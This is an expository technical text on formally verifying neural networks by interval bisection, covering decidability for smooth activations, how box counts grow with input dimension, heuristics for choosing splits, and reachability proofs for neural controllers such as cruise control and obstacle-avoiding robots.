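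Repeated halving of [0, 1] never cuts at 1/3, so some box always contains inputs on both sides of that point. On that box, h lies in [0, 1], so both second-layer neurons lie in [0, 1] and the output interval is [−1, 1]. Algorithm 1 therefore returns "Uncertain" at every tolerance. A steep logistic function, such as σ(1000z), does have a bounded slope, but the bound is 250, so boxes near the steep part may have to be very narrow.

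Considering h = 0 and h = 1 separately solves the problem, since the output is 0 in both cases. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) builds an exact method on such case distinctions. For a ReLU neuron, the method divides the set of possible values at zero, sets the neuron's value to 0 in the negative part, and leaves the other part unchanged. For a leaky ReLU, it multiplies the neuron's value in the negative part by a small constant instead. The method also covers the unit step and "hard" versions of tanh and the logistic function, which are made of straight pieces. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but it is always finite.

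### Why smooth activations are harder to settle exactly

Tanh and the logistic function are not made of finitely many straight pieces. An exact solver for these activations has to handle exponentials, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always do that.

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finite time. Alfred Tarski showed that the truth of statements about real numbers is decidable when they use addition, multiplication and comparison. It has been an open problem since the 1950s whether this is also true when the statements can use the exponential function.

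Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect this problem to neural networks in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. Their theorem covers networks that may use ReLU, the logistic function, tanh and NLReLU(z) = ln(max(0, z) + 1). They prove that verification of these networks is decidable exactly when real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable.

One direction of the proof shows that an algorithm for arithmetic with exponentials could verify any of these networks. The equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and similar equations describe the other activations.

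For the other direction, Isac and colleagues build the natural logarithm out of activations. For x above 1, ln(x) = NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they use the identity

ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. A verification question can express an inverse by asking for a number a with σ(a) = x. Logarithms then provide multiplication, because ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(ab) for positive a and b, and from there the proof reaches a restricted exponential function that is known to be just as hard.

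This direction depends on NLReLU, a rarely used activation, and Isac and colleagues list removing it as future work. The paper's introduction refers more loosely to smooth and piecewise-smooth activations in general. For networks with only tanh or logistic neurons, the theorem shows that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but not that a negative answer would make it undecidable. Verification of such networks is already known to be decidable when they have a single hidden layer. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes state the equivalence for the same four activations and still treat Tarski's problem as open.

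Softmax and layer normalisation cause similar trouble in practice. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which proves properties of networks after an engineer has removed a skill from them, uses an exact solver for a small ReLU network. It can't use one for a standard transformer, because exponentials and divisions fall outside linear arithmetic. Instead, it computes sound bounds to get a lower limit on the size of the input region where a claim holds, and searches for violations to get an upper limit.

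### What a margin makes possible

Algorithm 1 needs only upper and lower bounds for the activation at given points, so it doesn't have to solve equations with exponentials. A computer can calculate these bounds for tanh as accurately as necessary. The margin theorem therefore still applies, and any tolerance below the margin divided by γ produces the verdict "Safe".

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Isac and colleagues, because their proof relies on exact equations between network values, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the answer. For interval analysis, the hard cases are networks whose outputs touch the edge of the unsafe region without entering its interior. If the input set is a box, interval analysis eventually decides every other network with bounded slopes, provided it keeps reducing the tolerance and tests the centre of every undecided box. For ReLU networks, an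 exact solver can also decide the touching cases.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a version of the problem that leaves out such borderline cases. This version assumes that either some output lies within a distance δ of the unsafe region or every output is more than 2δ away, and the task is to decide which. For a network with one output, Algorithm 1 can always do this if we widen the unsafe region by δ on every side and choose a tolerance below δ/γ. If all outputs are more than 2δ from the original region, they are all more than δ from the widened region, so the verdict is "Safe". If some output is within δ of the original region, it lies in the widened region, so the verdict must be "Uncertain".

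The promise makes the problem decidable, but Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for tanh, the logistic function, GELU, SiLU and ELU, even for networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer. Their proof starts from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, for which verification is already NP-complete, and approximates them with smooth networks two neurons wider, keeping the error within the promised gap. A margin therefore guarantees that bisection will finish, but it may still need far too many boxes.

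## How does the cost grow with the number of inputs, and which side should be cut?

Halving every side of a box gives 4 boxes when the network has two inputs, 512 when it has nine and about a trillion when it has forty. Guiding the cuts by the specification avoids many of these boxes, and the number avoided depends mainly on how much of the input set lies close to a violation.

### Counting boxes from the margin

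Let m(x) be the distance from the network's output at x to the unsafe region. The margin m in the previous sections is the smallest value of m(x). By the argument used for the tolerance, the algorithm discards any box that contains x and is narrower than m(x)/γ, where γ is the width constant.

Boxes of width about m(x)/γ are thus narrow enough near x. With d inputs, each has volume (m(x)/γ)^d, so a unit of volume near x holds about (γ/m(x))^d of them. Adding these up over the unit cube gives an idealised count:

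N = ∫ (γ/m(x))^d dx.

A uniform grid has to use the narrowest width everywhere, so its count is (γ/m)^d.

Bisection can't produce boxes of every width, but it produces at most 2^d times the idealised count N. Suppose the algorithm always cuts the longest side and has to cut the starting cube. Every final box is then half of a doubtful box of some width w. The doubtful box's sides are all w or w/2 long, and the cut halves one of the longest, so the final box has a volume of at least (w/2)^d. Because the box that was cut was doubtful, w is at least m(x)/γ for every x in it. The final box around x therefore has a volume of at least (m(x)/(2γ))^d, and adding up as before gives at most 2^d·N boxes.

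For example, suppose γ = 1 and the margin rises linearly from 0.1 to 1.1 along x1, regardless of the other inputs. With two or more inputs, the integral is (10^(d−1) − 1/1.1^(d−1))/(d−1), and the grid has 10^d cells.

| Inputs | Guided boxes | Grid cells | Guided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 9% |
| 4 | 333 | 10,000 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 12.5 million | 1 billion | 1.25% |
| 16 | 67 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 0.67% |

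The saving grows with the number of inputs because the thin part of the input set accounts for a shrinking share of the grid's work. But each added input still multiplies the guided count by almost ten. Each enclosure takes an estimated 2.6 milliseconds for the random network. At that rate, with nine inputs, the guided search would take about 18 hours, including the time spent on boxes it later cuts, and the grid would take about 30 days. With 16 inputs, even the guided search would take about 11,000 years.

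Setting γ to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but a real network with this margin would have a larger γ. If γ were 1, the enclosure of the whole cube would be at most 1 wide and would contain an output 1.1 away from the unsafe region, so a single box would be enough. A larger γ multiplies both counts by γ^d and leaves the share unchanged. With nine inputs, halving γ divides both counts by 512.

If the margin is equally small everywhere, the integral equals the number of cells in the grid, so guidance saves no cells. Bisection is then slower than using a grid with the same cells, which may have happened in the nine-pixel experiment.

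The integral gives an upper bound on the number of boxes the algorithm needs. For the small network, y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2), where outputs of −0.25 or less are unsafe, γ is 4 and the integral comes to about 38, but the algorithm finished with six boxes. The grid formula gives 256 cells, but 16 were enough. Both formulas overestimate because they use the maximum width the theorem allows for each enclosure, and most enclosures are narrower.

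### The cluster problem

The way the count grows as the smallest margin m shrinks depends on the shape of the thin region. The integral gives four simple cases:

| Where the margin is smallest | Growth of the count as m shrinks |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | (1/m)^d |
| On a whole face, rising linearly away from it | (1/m)^(d−1) |
| At one interior point, rising quadratically | (1/m)^(d/2) |
| At one corner, rising linearly in every direction | log(1/m) |

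In the corner case, if the margin rises at a rate c, the logarithm is multiplied by (γ/c)^d. Since c is never larger than γ, this factor is at least 1, and it grows exponentially with d whenever c is smaller than γ.

Researchers in global optimisation know the interior case as the cluster problem. They search for a function's minimum by bisecting boxes, and discard a box when its lower bound exceeds the function's value at some tested point. Du and Kearfott, in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, analysed why such searches end with a cluster of small boxes around each minimum. At a small distance r from a minimum, the function has risen only in proportion to r², while the excess width of interval bounds on a box of width w is proportional to w. The search can't discard a box until r² is large enough compared with w, so the cluster has a radius proportional to √w and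 contains about (√w/w)^d = (1/w)^(d/2) boxes.

When the bounds' excess shrinks with w² instead, the radius of the crowd is proportional to w, so the number of boxes in it stays the same as w shrinks. Du and Kearfott tested both kinds of bounds on (x1 + 1)² + (x2 − 1)². Their second-order bounds used the mean value form, which takes the function's value at the centre of the box and adds a bound on its slope times the distance from the centre. The table gives the number of boxes left at the end.

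| Largest permitted width | First-order bounds | Second-order bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 119 | 13 |
| 1/20 | 236 | 12 |
| 1/40 | 467 | 14 |
| 1/80 | 927 | 12 |
| 1/160 | 1,057 | 11 |

With two inputs, the theory predicts that halving the width doubles the first-order count, and the first three steps match this closely.

Interval arithmetic on a network is first-order, so Algorithm 1 can suffer from the cluster problem whenever the network comes closest to violating its specification in the interior of the input set. With second-order bounds, the number of boxes needed near the minimum no longer depends on the tolerance, but it may still depend on the number of inputs, d. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) studies bounds with an excess of at most K·w² on a box of width w, near a minimum whose smallest curvature is λ. If K is at most λ/8, one box can cover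 the whole region that the search can't discard. If K is at most λ/4, 1 + 2d boxes are enough. Once K exceeds 9λ/4, the estimated number of boxes grows exponentially with d. Two second-order methods can therefore differ enormously in the number of boxes they need when there are many inputs. These results assume that the minimum lies inside a box, not on a boundary shared by several boxes.

### How much any sampling method must pay

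Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, reach the same kind of integral from a different problem. A program can evaluate a function f at any points it chooses. It knows nothing else about f except a limit L on how fast f can change. The program has to find a point where f is within ε of its maximum and prove that it has done so. They show that the best possible program needs a number of evaluations nearly proportional to

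∫ dx/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

This has the same form as the count for Algorithm 1. If a network has one output and values at or above a threshold are unsafe, m(x) is the threshold minus f(x), which equals max f − f(x) + m. The smallest margin, m, therefore takes the place of ε. Hansen and colleagues proved the upper bound for one input in 1991 and thought it would be difficult to extend to several inputs.

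The lower bound on the number of evaluations holds even for a program that already knows f when it chooses the points, because it must still rule out every other function that agrees with f at those points and respects the limit L. For a constant function, any point is a maximum, so finding one is trivial. Proving that it is a maximum takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, since a narrow bump could lie between the tested points. Similarly, a network whose outputs all lie just outside the unsafe region may pass every test and still need the most evaluations to prove safe.

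An exception occurs when L is exactly the function's steepest slope. For this case, Bachoc and colleagues give an example with two or more inputs where two evaluations complete the proof. The linear margin with γ = 1 needs only a single box for a similar reason.

A verifier can read the network's weights, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. But the bound does show how little a verifier gains from reading them if it reduces them to one constant. It can use more of the information in the weights by estimating how strongly the output depends on each input.

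### Choosing the side

Cutting the longest side guarantees that Algorithm 1 terminates, but it ignores how strongly each input affects the output. Suppose the width of the enclosure is at most G1·w1 + … + Gd·wd, where wj is the length of side j and Gj measures the influence of input j. For a network with one output, we can compute such Gj by replacing each entry of the weight matrices with its absolute value and multiplying the resulting matrices together with the slope bounds.

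If two inputs have influences of 9 and 1 and the margin is 1 everywhere, square boxes can have sides of 1/10, so the unit square needs about 100 of them. Boxes with sides of 1/18 and 1/2 have the same bound on their enclosures, but only 36 are needed. The best shape makes the products Gj·wj of influence and width equal, so the program always cuts the side with the largest product and never cuts an input with no influence.

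On the small network, the analysis never finishes if the influence is replaced with the network's actual slope at the centre of the box. At the centre of the unit square, the slope is −0.58 in x1 and 1.42 in x2, so this rule cuts x2. In the lower half, the scores (width times slope) are 0.34 for x1 and 0.77 for x2, so it cuts x2 again. Each further cut roughly halves both scores and leaves x2 ahead, so the rule keeps cutting x2 in the lowest box and never settles it. The network's slope in x1 is small there because two opposing effects nearly cancel, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation. The rule should instead score each side by how much cutting it would improve the computed bound, which can be quite different from how much the output changes.

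Trial cuts measure that improvement directly. The program bisects the box along each side in turn, computes the enclosures of both halves, and keeps the cut whose worse half has the best bound. On the unit square, cutting x1 raises the worst lower bound from −0.762 to −0.462, and cutting x2 leaves it unchanged. The program therefore cuts x1, then cuts it again in both halves, which gives the four upright strips that prove the specification. But each decision takes 2d enclosures, compared with two for a fixed rule. Trial cuts need 13 evaluations to produce their four boxes, while the longest-side rule needs 11 to produce six. Trial cuts are worthwhile only when their better choices save more evaluations than the trials add.

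### Inputs that need no cutting

The four strips can also be found without any trials, because the output always rises with x2. A program can prove this by applying interval arithmetic to the slope. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z). On the unit square, x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so the slope of the first tanh lies in [0.07, 1]. Since x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], the slope of the second lies in [0.42, 1]. By the chain rule, the network's slope in x2 is the sum of these two slopes, which lies in about [0.49, 2].

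The slope is positive everywhere, so for each x1 the output is smallest at x2 = 0. To prove a lower bound, the program can fix x2 at 0 and search over x1 alone. This monotonicity test reduces the proof to four boxes and seven evaluations, plus one calculation of the slope bounds. If outputs of −0.1 or less are unsafe, the proof needs 12 boxes with this test and 22 with the longest-side rule.

| Rule, with outputs of −0.25 or less unsafe | Final boxes | Evaluations |
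|---|---|---|
| Longest side | 6 | 11 |
| Width times slope at the centre | Never finishes | |
| Trial cuts | 4 | 13 |
| Monotonicity test, then x1 only | 4 | 7, plus slope bounds |

The test does even better for an upper bound. The largest output occurs at x2 = 1, so the program fixes x2 there and bounds the slope in x1 again. The slope is now a number in [0.07, 0.42] minus a number in [0.42, 1], so it is never positive, and the maximum is at x1 = 0. One run of the network at (0, 1) then gives the exact maximum, 1.523. The plain enclosure over the unit square reaches 1.726, so with that alone the program would have to cut the square to prove that the output stays below 1.6.

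Optimisers use a stronger form of the same test. Du and Kearfott describe how a search for an interior minimum can discard a whole box if the slope bounds for an input exclude zero, because a smooth function has zero slope at such a minimum. A verifier can't discard the box, since the lowest output may lie on its edge, but it can drop that input from the search.

Each dropped input lowers the exponent in the count. If the test fixes four of the nine inputs in the earlier case, and the margin has the same profile over the remaining five, the idealised count falls from 12.5 million to 2,500. The test fails for an input whose slope bounds include zero. Slope bounds computed by interval arithmetic widen with depth, like output bounds, so on a large box in a deep network most of them will probably include zero. The program can repeat the test after each cut, when the bounds are tighter. If the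 unsafe region depends on several outputs, the program has to test the combination of outputs in each inequality separately, and different inequalities may need the same input fixed at different ends of its range.

### What comparisons have found

Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, compared four rules for choosing which side to cut on a wide range of optimisation problems. All four guarantee convergence, but they differed substantially in running time, memory and number of evaluations, and two brought substantial improvements. Those tests predate modern network verification, but the same choice appears in current verifiers. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls cutting the longest edge "naive branching". Its alternative picks the most sensitive input from the linear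 lower bound that the verifier has already computed, without trial cuts. *BernBRS* (2026) scores each possible split by how much it should reduce the remaining gap and takes the best one, which may cut through an input or restrict some of the neurons.

No practical rule is likely to find the best cut every time. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, studied which division of the input set into two parts most reduces the error of bounds from linear programming. Finding the best division within the family they considered is NP-hard, so they minimised a worst-case limit on the error, which has a simple formula. The resulting cut generally isn't parallel to the sides of the box, so an algorithm that stores only boxes can't use it.

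A verifier can also use the specification to discard inputs without a cut. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses sets that record how each output depends on the inputs, so a condition on the output becomes a condition on the inputs. In its example, two inputs β1 and β2 each run from −1 to 1, one output is 1 + β1/2 − β2/2, and values of 1.5 and above are unsafe. An unsafe input must then satisfy β1 − β2 ≥ 1, which leaves a triangle in one corner with an eighth of the square's area. The verifier drops the rest, computes tighter bounds for the triangle, and repeats the process. If there is still a part it cannot decide, it splits that part and continues. In the paper's tests, discarding inputs this way considerably reduced the number of parts the verifier had to check.

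## What guides the cutting when the network steers a machine?

Algorithm 1 stops cutting a box once its enclosure lies outside the unsafe region. This test requires an unsafe region for the network's outputs, but a network that steers a machine usually has none. For example, the same acceleration from a cruise controller can be harmless on an empty road and dangerous behind a braking lorry. The specification concerns the machine's state, such as its position and speed, which the network's output affects only through the laws of motion.

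A verifier has to compute the range of possible commands, work out where those commands can take the machine, and repeat this for the next command. The range should be tight, but there is no unsafe region to show which cells are worth cutting. In their 2020 paper on control systems, Xiang and colleagues use test runs to choose the cells.

### Test runs as a guide

The simulation-guided search works as follows:

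1. Run the network on a number of inputs and take the smallest box around the outputs, the sample box.
2. Compute the enclosure of the whole input box. If it lies inside the sample box, keep it and leave the input box uncut.
3. Otherwise, bisect the input box and treat each half the same way, down to a chosen tolerance.
4. Return the union of all the enclosures.

The samples are actual outputs of the network, so any box around the output set must contain the sample box. A cell whose enclosure lies inside the sample box can't push the final box outward, so cutting it would achieve nothing. The samples play no part in the proof, so if they miss an extreme output, the search cuts more cells than necessary but the result is still sound.

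The small network computes y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2) on the unit square. At the nine sample points whose coordinates are 0, ½ or 1, its outputs run from 0 to 1.523, which happens to be the exact range. With a tolerance of 1/8, the search ends with 29 cells, most of them along the bottom edge and near the corner (0, 1), where the output reaches its extremes. A uniform grid of the same fineness has 64 cells. Both give the interval [−0.124, 1.571] for the output.

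The search and the grid always give the same range if the search cuts every remaining cell down to the grid's size. Where the search stops early, the grid's smaller cells can't widen the grid's range because, by inclusion monotonicity, their enclosures lie inside the sample box. Everywhere else, the two methods use the same cells.

The printed algorithm has an error that makes it unsound. When it reaches a cell too narrow to cut, it has already removed that cell from its list, so the final union, which includes only the cells still listed, omits that cell's enclosure. The program should put the cell back before stopping. It should also continue with the other cells, because stopping at the first narrow one can leave large parts of the input set uncut, depending on the order of the cells.

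Xiang and colleagues tested the search on the robot arm, with 1,000 test runs and a tolerance of 0.01:

| | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-guided search | 397 | 0.1423 s |
| Uniform grid | 16,384 | 4.4254 s |

Both methods put the arm's end between −12.0258 and 1.1173 in one coordinate and between 2.8432 and 14.8902 in the other, well inside the permitted rectangle. The identical ranges suggest that both programs used the same interval bounds, since the looser bounds of the 2017 method would have given wider ranges. If so, this comparison measures the effect of guidance alone, unlike the 2018 experiments.

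However, working without a specification takes a lot of computation. Algorithm 1 proved the same arm safe with 15 boxes because it could stop as soon as each enclosure fitted inside the permitted rectangle, whereas the simulation-guided search had to find the edge of the range to within the tolerance.

Its result is also tight only around its outer edge. If the output set has a gap in the middle, the search does not cut the cells around the gap, because their enclosures already lie inside the sample box.

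### One step of the loop

A digital controller reads its sensors at regular intervals and holds each command until the next reading. Xiang and colleagues analyze one interval at a time, starting from a set that contains every state the machine could be in when the interval begins. They compute the range of sensor readings for that set, and the simulation-guided search then encloses the network's commands for those readings. A separate program uses the machine's differential equation to enclose every state the machine can reach during the interval under any of those commands. The states at the end of the interval are the starting set for the next one.

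Their example is an adaptive cruise control system. One car follows another, and the lead car brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. Its inputs are the driver's chosen speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and its output is the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration a follows the command u with a delay:

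a′ = −2a + 2u − 0.001·v²,

where v is the car's speed and a′ is the rate of change of a. The distance must always exceed 10 + 1.4·v. The network issues a command every 0.2 seconds, and the proof has to cover 5 seconds, or 25 steps.

At the start, the lead car is between 94 and 96 metres along the road and the following car is between 10 and 11. Each travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The distance between them is therefore between 83 and 86 metres, and their relative speed is between −0.2 and 0.2 metres per second. These ranges go into the network as an input box.

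The paper doesn't give the enclosure of the first command, so suppose it is [−1, 0]. Solving the equation for both cars over 0.2 seconds gives the input box for the second step:

| Network input | At the start | After 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 30 to 30.2 | 29.95 to 30.18 |
| Distance | 83 to 86 | 82.96 to 86.04 |
| Relative speed | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.27 to 0.17 |

The required distance is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2, or about 52.3 metres, so the first interval is safe.

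Xiang and colleagues applied the full procedure with 100,000 test runs and a tolerance of 0.1. They used CORA, an established reachability program, for the differential equation. The enclosure of the distance never touched the forbidden region, so the system is safe for the 5 seconds.

But this is an easy case for the controller. If the network commanded zero acceleration throughout, the gap would shrink by about 21.5 metres at most, leaving at least 61 metres when no more than 52.3 are needed. The proof therefore shows only that the network doesn't accelerate hard toward a braking car. A longer horizon or a shorter initial distance would have tested whether it brakes in time.

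### How the over-estimates accumulate

Each step starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so any excess in that enclosure widens the next input box and loosens the bounds on the next command. Over twenty-five steps, a small excess can become large, even if the network's enclosure is exact at every step.

Suppose a machine's state is a single number x in [−1, 1], the network commands u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true next state is x/2, so the true range halves at each step. The exact range of commands is [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding it to the range of states gives [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5], so the computed range grows by half at each step. After 25 steps, the computed range is about 25,000 times its original width, although the true range has shrunk almost to zero.

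This is the dependency problem again, now between the machine and its controller. A good controller corrects most strongly when the state is furthest from its target, but the calculation pairs every possible state with every possible command. Finer cutting inside the network can't help, because the range of commands is already exact.

Keeping each cell of states paired with its own commands would help. With ten cells of width 0.2, the next state then lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. The procedure of Xiang and colleagues loses this pairing because it merges the commands from all cells before using the differential equation. Newer verifiers can keep the pairing for at least one step. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* treats the network and the machine's equations as one function of the state, so that linear bounds can cancel x against −x/2.

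Boxes cause a second kind of growth, which engineers call the wrapping effect. If the machine's motion turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the motion repeats this turn at every step, the true set returns to its original position after eight steps, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Cutting the set into smaller pieces doesn't prevent this growth either if the program encloses all the pieces in a single box after each step.

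*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, reports that early combinations of network analysis with tools for differential equations often had large over-approximation errors. The cruise-control proof still worked because the horizon was short, the changes per step were small and the margin was wide.

### Cutting the worst cell first

The simulation-guided search decides which cells need no more cutting, but not which of the others to cut first. The order matters when a controller has to compute bounds while the machine is moving and can do only a fixed amount of work. Everett and colleagues therefore always cut the cell whose bound extends furthest outside the sample box, as in their robot-arm test, because that cell determines how far the overall bound reaches. Besides interval arithmetic and CROWN, they tried Fast-Lin, another linear relaxation.

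The table adds Fast-Lin and worst-first cutting to their comparison of output-box errors on random networks with 100 hidden neurons. Each search could again use up to 100 bounding calls.

| | No cutting | Simulation-guided | Worst cell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 77.7 | 4.06 | 3.44 |
| Fast-Lin | 4.62 | 0.0170 | 0.0548 |
| CROWN | 3.29 | 0.0123 | 0.0532 |

Elsewhere, Everett and colleagues measure error as the extra area divided by the true area. If the table uses the same measure, 77.7 means the box's area is almost 79 times the true area. A single CROWN calculation was slightly better than 100 interval calculations with the best cutting.

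Cutting the worst cell first helped interval arithmetic a little, but with CROWN its error was more than four times that of the older order. When the goal was the convex hull of the outputs, the tightest shape around them without dents, it reduced CROWN's error from 0.109 to 0.0665. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that cutting the worst cell doesn't always tighten the overall bound, because other cells may reach almost as far. The choice of order mattered much less than the choice of bounds.

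On a much deeper network, interval arithmetic gave useless bounds, with an error of 8.17 billion without cutting and 267 million when the worst cell was cut first. A hundred calls can make the cells only about ten times narrower on each of two sides, and interval bounds tighten roughly in proportion, so cutting can't remove an error that large. CROWN with the same worst-first cutting reached an error of 0.118, which here beat the 0.203 it reached with the older order.

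Everett and colleagues also tried growing one large cell from an input whose output lies in the middle of the sample box. The cell expands as long as its enclosure stays inside that box, and the search then cuts only the rest of the input region. On a network with 50 hidden neurons, this saved five of 280 cells and left the error unchanged at 0.018.

Tighter bounds can also make a machine more efficient. In a simulation, one vehicle had to avoid another whose position it knew only to within half a metre. Its network estimated the value of each manoeuvre, and the vehicle used a lower bound on that value to allow for the uncertainty. With loose bounds, it took a wide detour and reached its goal in 9 seconds. When Everett and colleagues combined CROWN with worst-first cutting, the vehicle reached its goal in 7 seconds and still avoided the other one. The program needed only lower bounds, so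 it could ignore cells that affected only the upper bounds.

### Starting from the collision

A forward analysis can fail because the set of reachable states has a gap. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a robot around an obstacle. The robot passes above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. A single box around both groups of paths includes the obstacle between them, so the forward analysis couldn't prove the robot safe. Separating the groups would have required cutting the starting set exactly along the line where the network changes its choice.

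Rober and colleagues therefore worked backward from the obstacle, looking for all the states from which the network would steer into it. For a machine with linear equations of motion, one step works like this:

1. Ignore the network and find a box around every state from which some permitted command leads to the obstacle.
2. Bound the network's commands on that box between two linear functions, using CROWN.
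3. Use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which a command between those bounds leads to the obstacle.

The box from step 3 becomes the target for the previous time step. If none of the boxes touches the starting set, no collision is possible within the chosen number of time steps. In the obstacle example, the backward analysis proved the robot safe. It took 2 seconds, compared with half a second for the forward analysis.

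The large box in step 1 makes the network's bounds loose, so the program has to cut it, again using test runs to choose where. It draws random states from the box and puts a smaller box around those that hit the target. The final answer must contain this smaller box anyway, so cutting inside it is pointless. The program cuts the cell that extends furthest from the smaller box and stops refining any cell from which linear programming rules out a collision.

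Rober and colleagues measured the effect of guided cutting on a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. The coarsest uniform grid that proved it safe had five cells per variable, or 15,625 in total, and took 1,365 seconds. The guided version used up to 750 cells and took 28 seconds. Both runs used the same other speed-ups, so the almost 50-fold difference comes from the cutting.

The backward analysis also exposed a design fault. In a version of the robot with nonlinear motion, the network gave the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π, where both ends mean "right". The angle changed from near 0 just above a certain line to near 2π just below it. Because the network is continuous, its output passed through π in between, which sent the robot left, straight at the obstacle. The states where this happened lay outside the starting set, so the proof still held, but a different choice of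 angles would have put them inside it.

The boxes still limit how tight the result can be. On a simpler machine, even a grid of 100 × 100 cells left some error, because a path could pass through the corners of successive boxes without entering the true set. Other shapes can reduce this error. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can represent sets with separate parts.

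### Interval methods for controllers in 2025 and 2026

A verifier can avoid accumulating errors by proving a property that involves no sequence of steps. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, does this for contraction, which means that two copies of a machine started in different states move steadily closer together. Contraction follows if an inequality holds at every state in a region. Interval arithmetic bounds the inequality's terms over a box of states, and a single eigenvalue calculation then checks the whole box.

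Davydov proposes halving every side when the check fails and repeating the check on the pieces, cutting further only where it still fails. This is Algorithm 1 with a different test, so a specification again guides the cutting. In his experiment, he used a uniform grid of 256 cells instead of this adaptive cutting, and trained the controller of an inverted pendulum until every cell passed. The certified region covers angles of up to about 160 degrees on either side of upright.

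The inequality guarantees only that the distance between the copies never grows, because the paper sets the required rate of contraction to zero for simplicity. A second trained network measures this distance. The inequality also applies only inside the region and doesn't by itself prove that the pendulum stays there.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, keep the sequence of steps but analyse all of them together. Their program, CLIPPER, represents the controller and the machine's equations over the whole horizon as one graph and propagates linear bounds through it. It first computes boxes step by step. If these fail to prove the specification, it tightens the bounds at the steps responsible. It estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bound that matters for the specification, then makes the cut with the largest estimated improvement. The specification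 therefore guides the cutting even though it concerns states many steps later.

CLIPPER can cut the set of states at a later step as well as at the start. Each piece then gets its own bounds for the rest of the horizon, which keeps states paired with their commands. Compared with cutting only the starting set, this reduced the volume of the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 on two test problems with 96 pieces, and took 15 to 25 percent longer.

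Interval tools are still used alongside such programs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four entrants in the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifying neural controllers, including immrax, a toolbox built on interval analysis. Akinwande and colleagues compared immrax with CLIPPER and CORA on the 12 problems from *ARCH-COMP25 category report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), after converting the problems to discrete time steps. The table shows some of the results, in seconds.

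| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | immrax | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | 20.0 | Inconclusive |
| Airplane | 12 | 14.6 | 61.1 | Inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | Inconclusive | 13.3 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | Inconclusive | 7.4 |

The airplane's specification is false, so its row gives the time to compute the reachable states. CLIPPER solved ten of the 12 problems, CORA eight and immrax seven. On the airplane, immrax was slower than CLIPPER but produced the smallest final set. It failed on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER also reports its results as boxes and had to cut much more on these problems. Akinwande and colleagues say CORA did better there because it uses zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that can turn with the vehicle.

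## What do tighter bounds, or cutting neurons instead of inputs, change?

Plain interval arithmetic needs many small boxes because it treats values that depend on the same inputs as independent. A verifier can reduce this problem by storing each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs, or by cutting the ranges of neurons instead of inputs. An engineer can also train the network so that its interval bounds are tight. The leading verifiers of 2026 store formulas and cut neurons, but several still cut inputs when a network has few of them.

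### Formulas in place of numbers

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented ReluVal, a verifier for ReLU networks, eight months before Algorithm 1 appeared. The paper's introductory example is a tiny steering network whose inputs are the distance x to another aircraft, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is their difference, which must stay below 20.

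Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], so the proof fails. ReluVal keeps the formulas and subtracts them, which leaves x + 2y. This lies in [6, 16], so the network is safe.

The subtraction is exact here because both ReLUs receive only positive sums and pass them on unchanged. If a ReLU's sum can be either positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then sets the lower formula to 0 and usually replaces the upper formula with the largest value it can take. Later layers can then no longer track how that neuron's output depends on the inputs. Wide input ranges cause this at many ReLUs, so ReluVal also bisects the input box.

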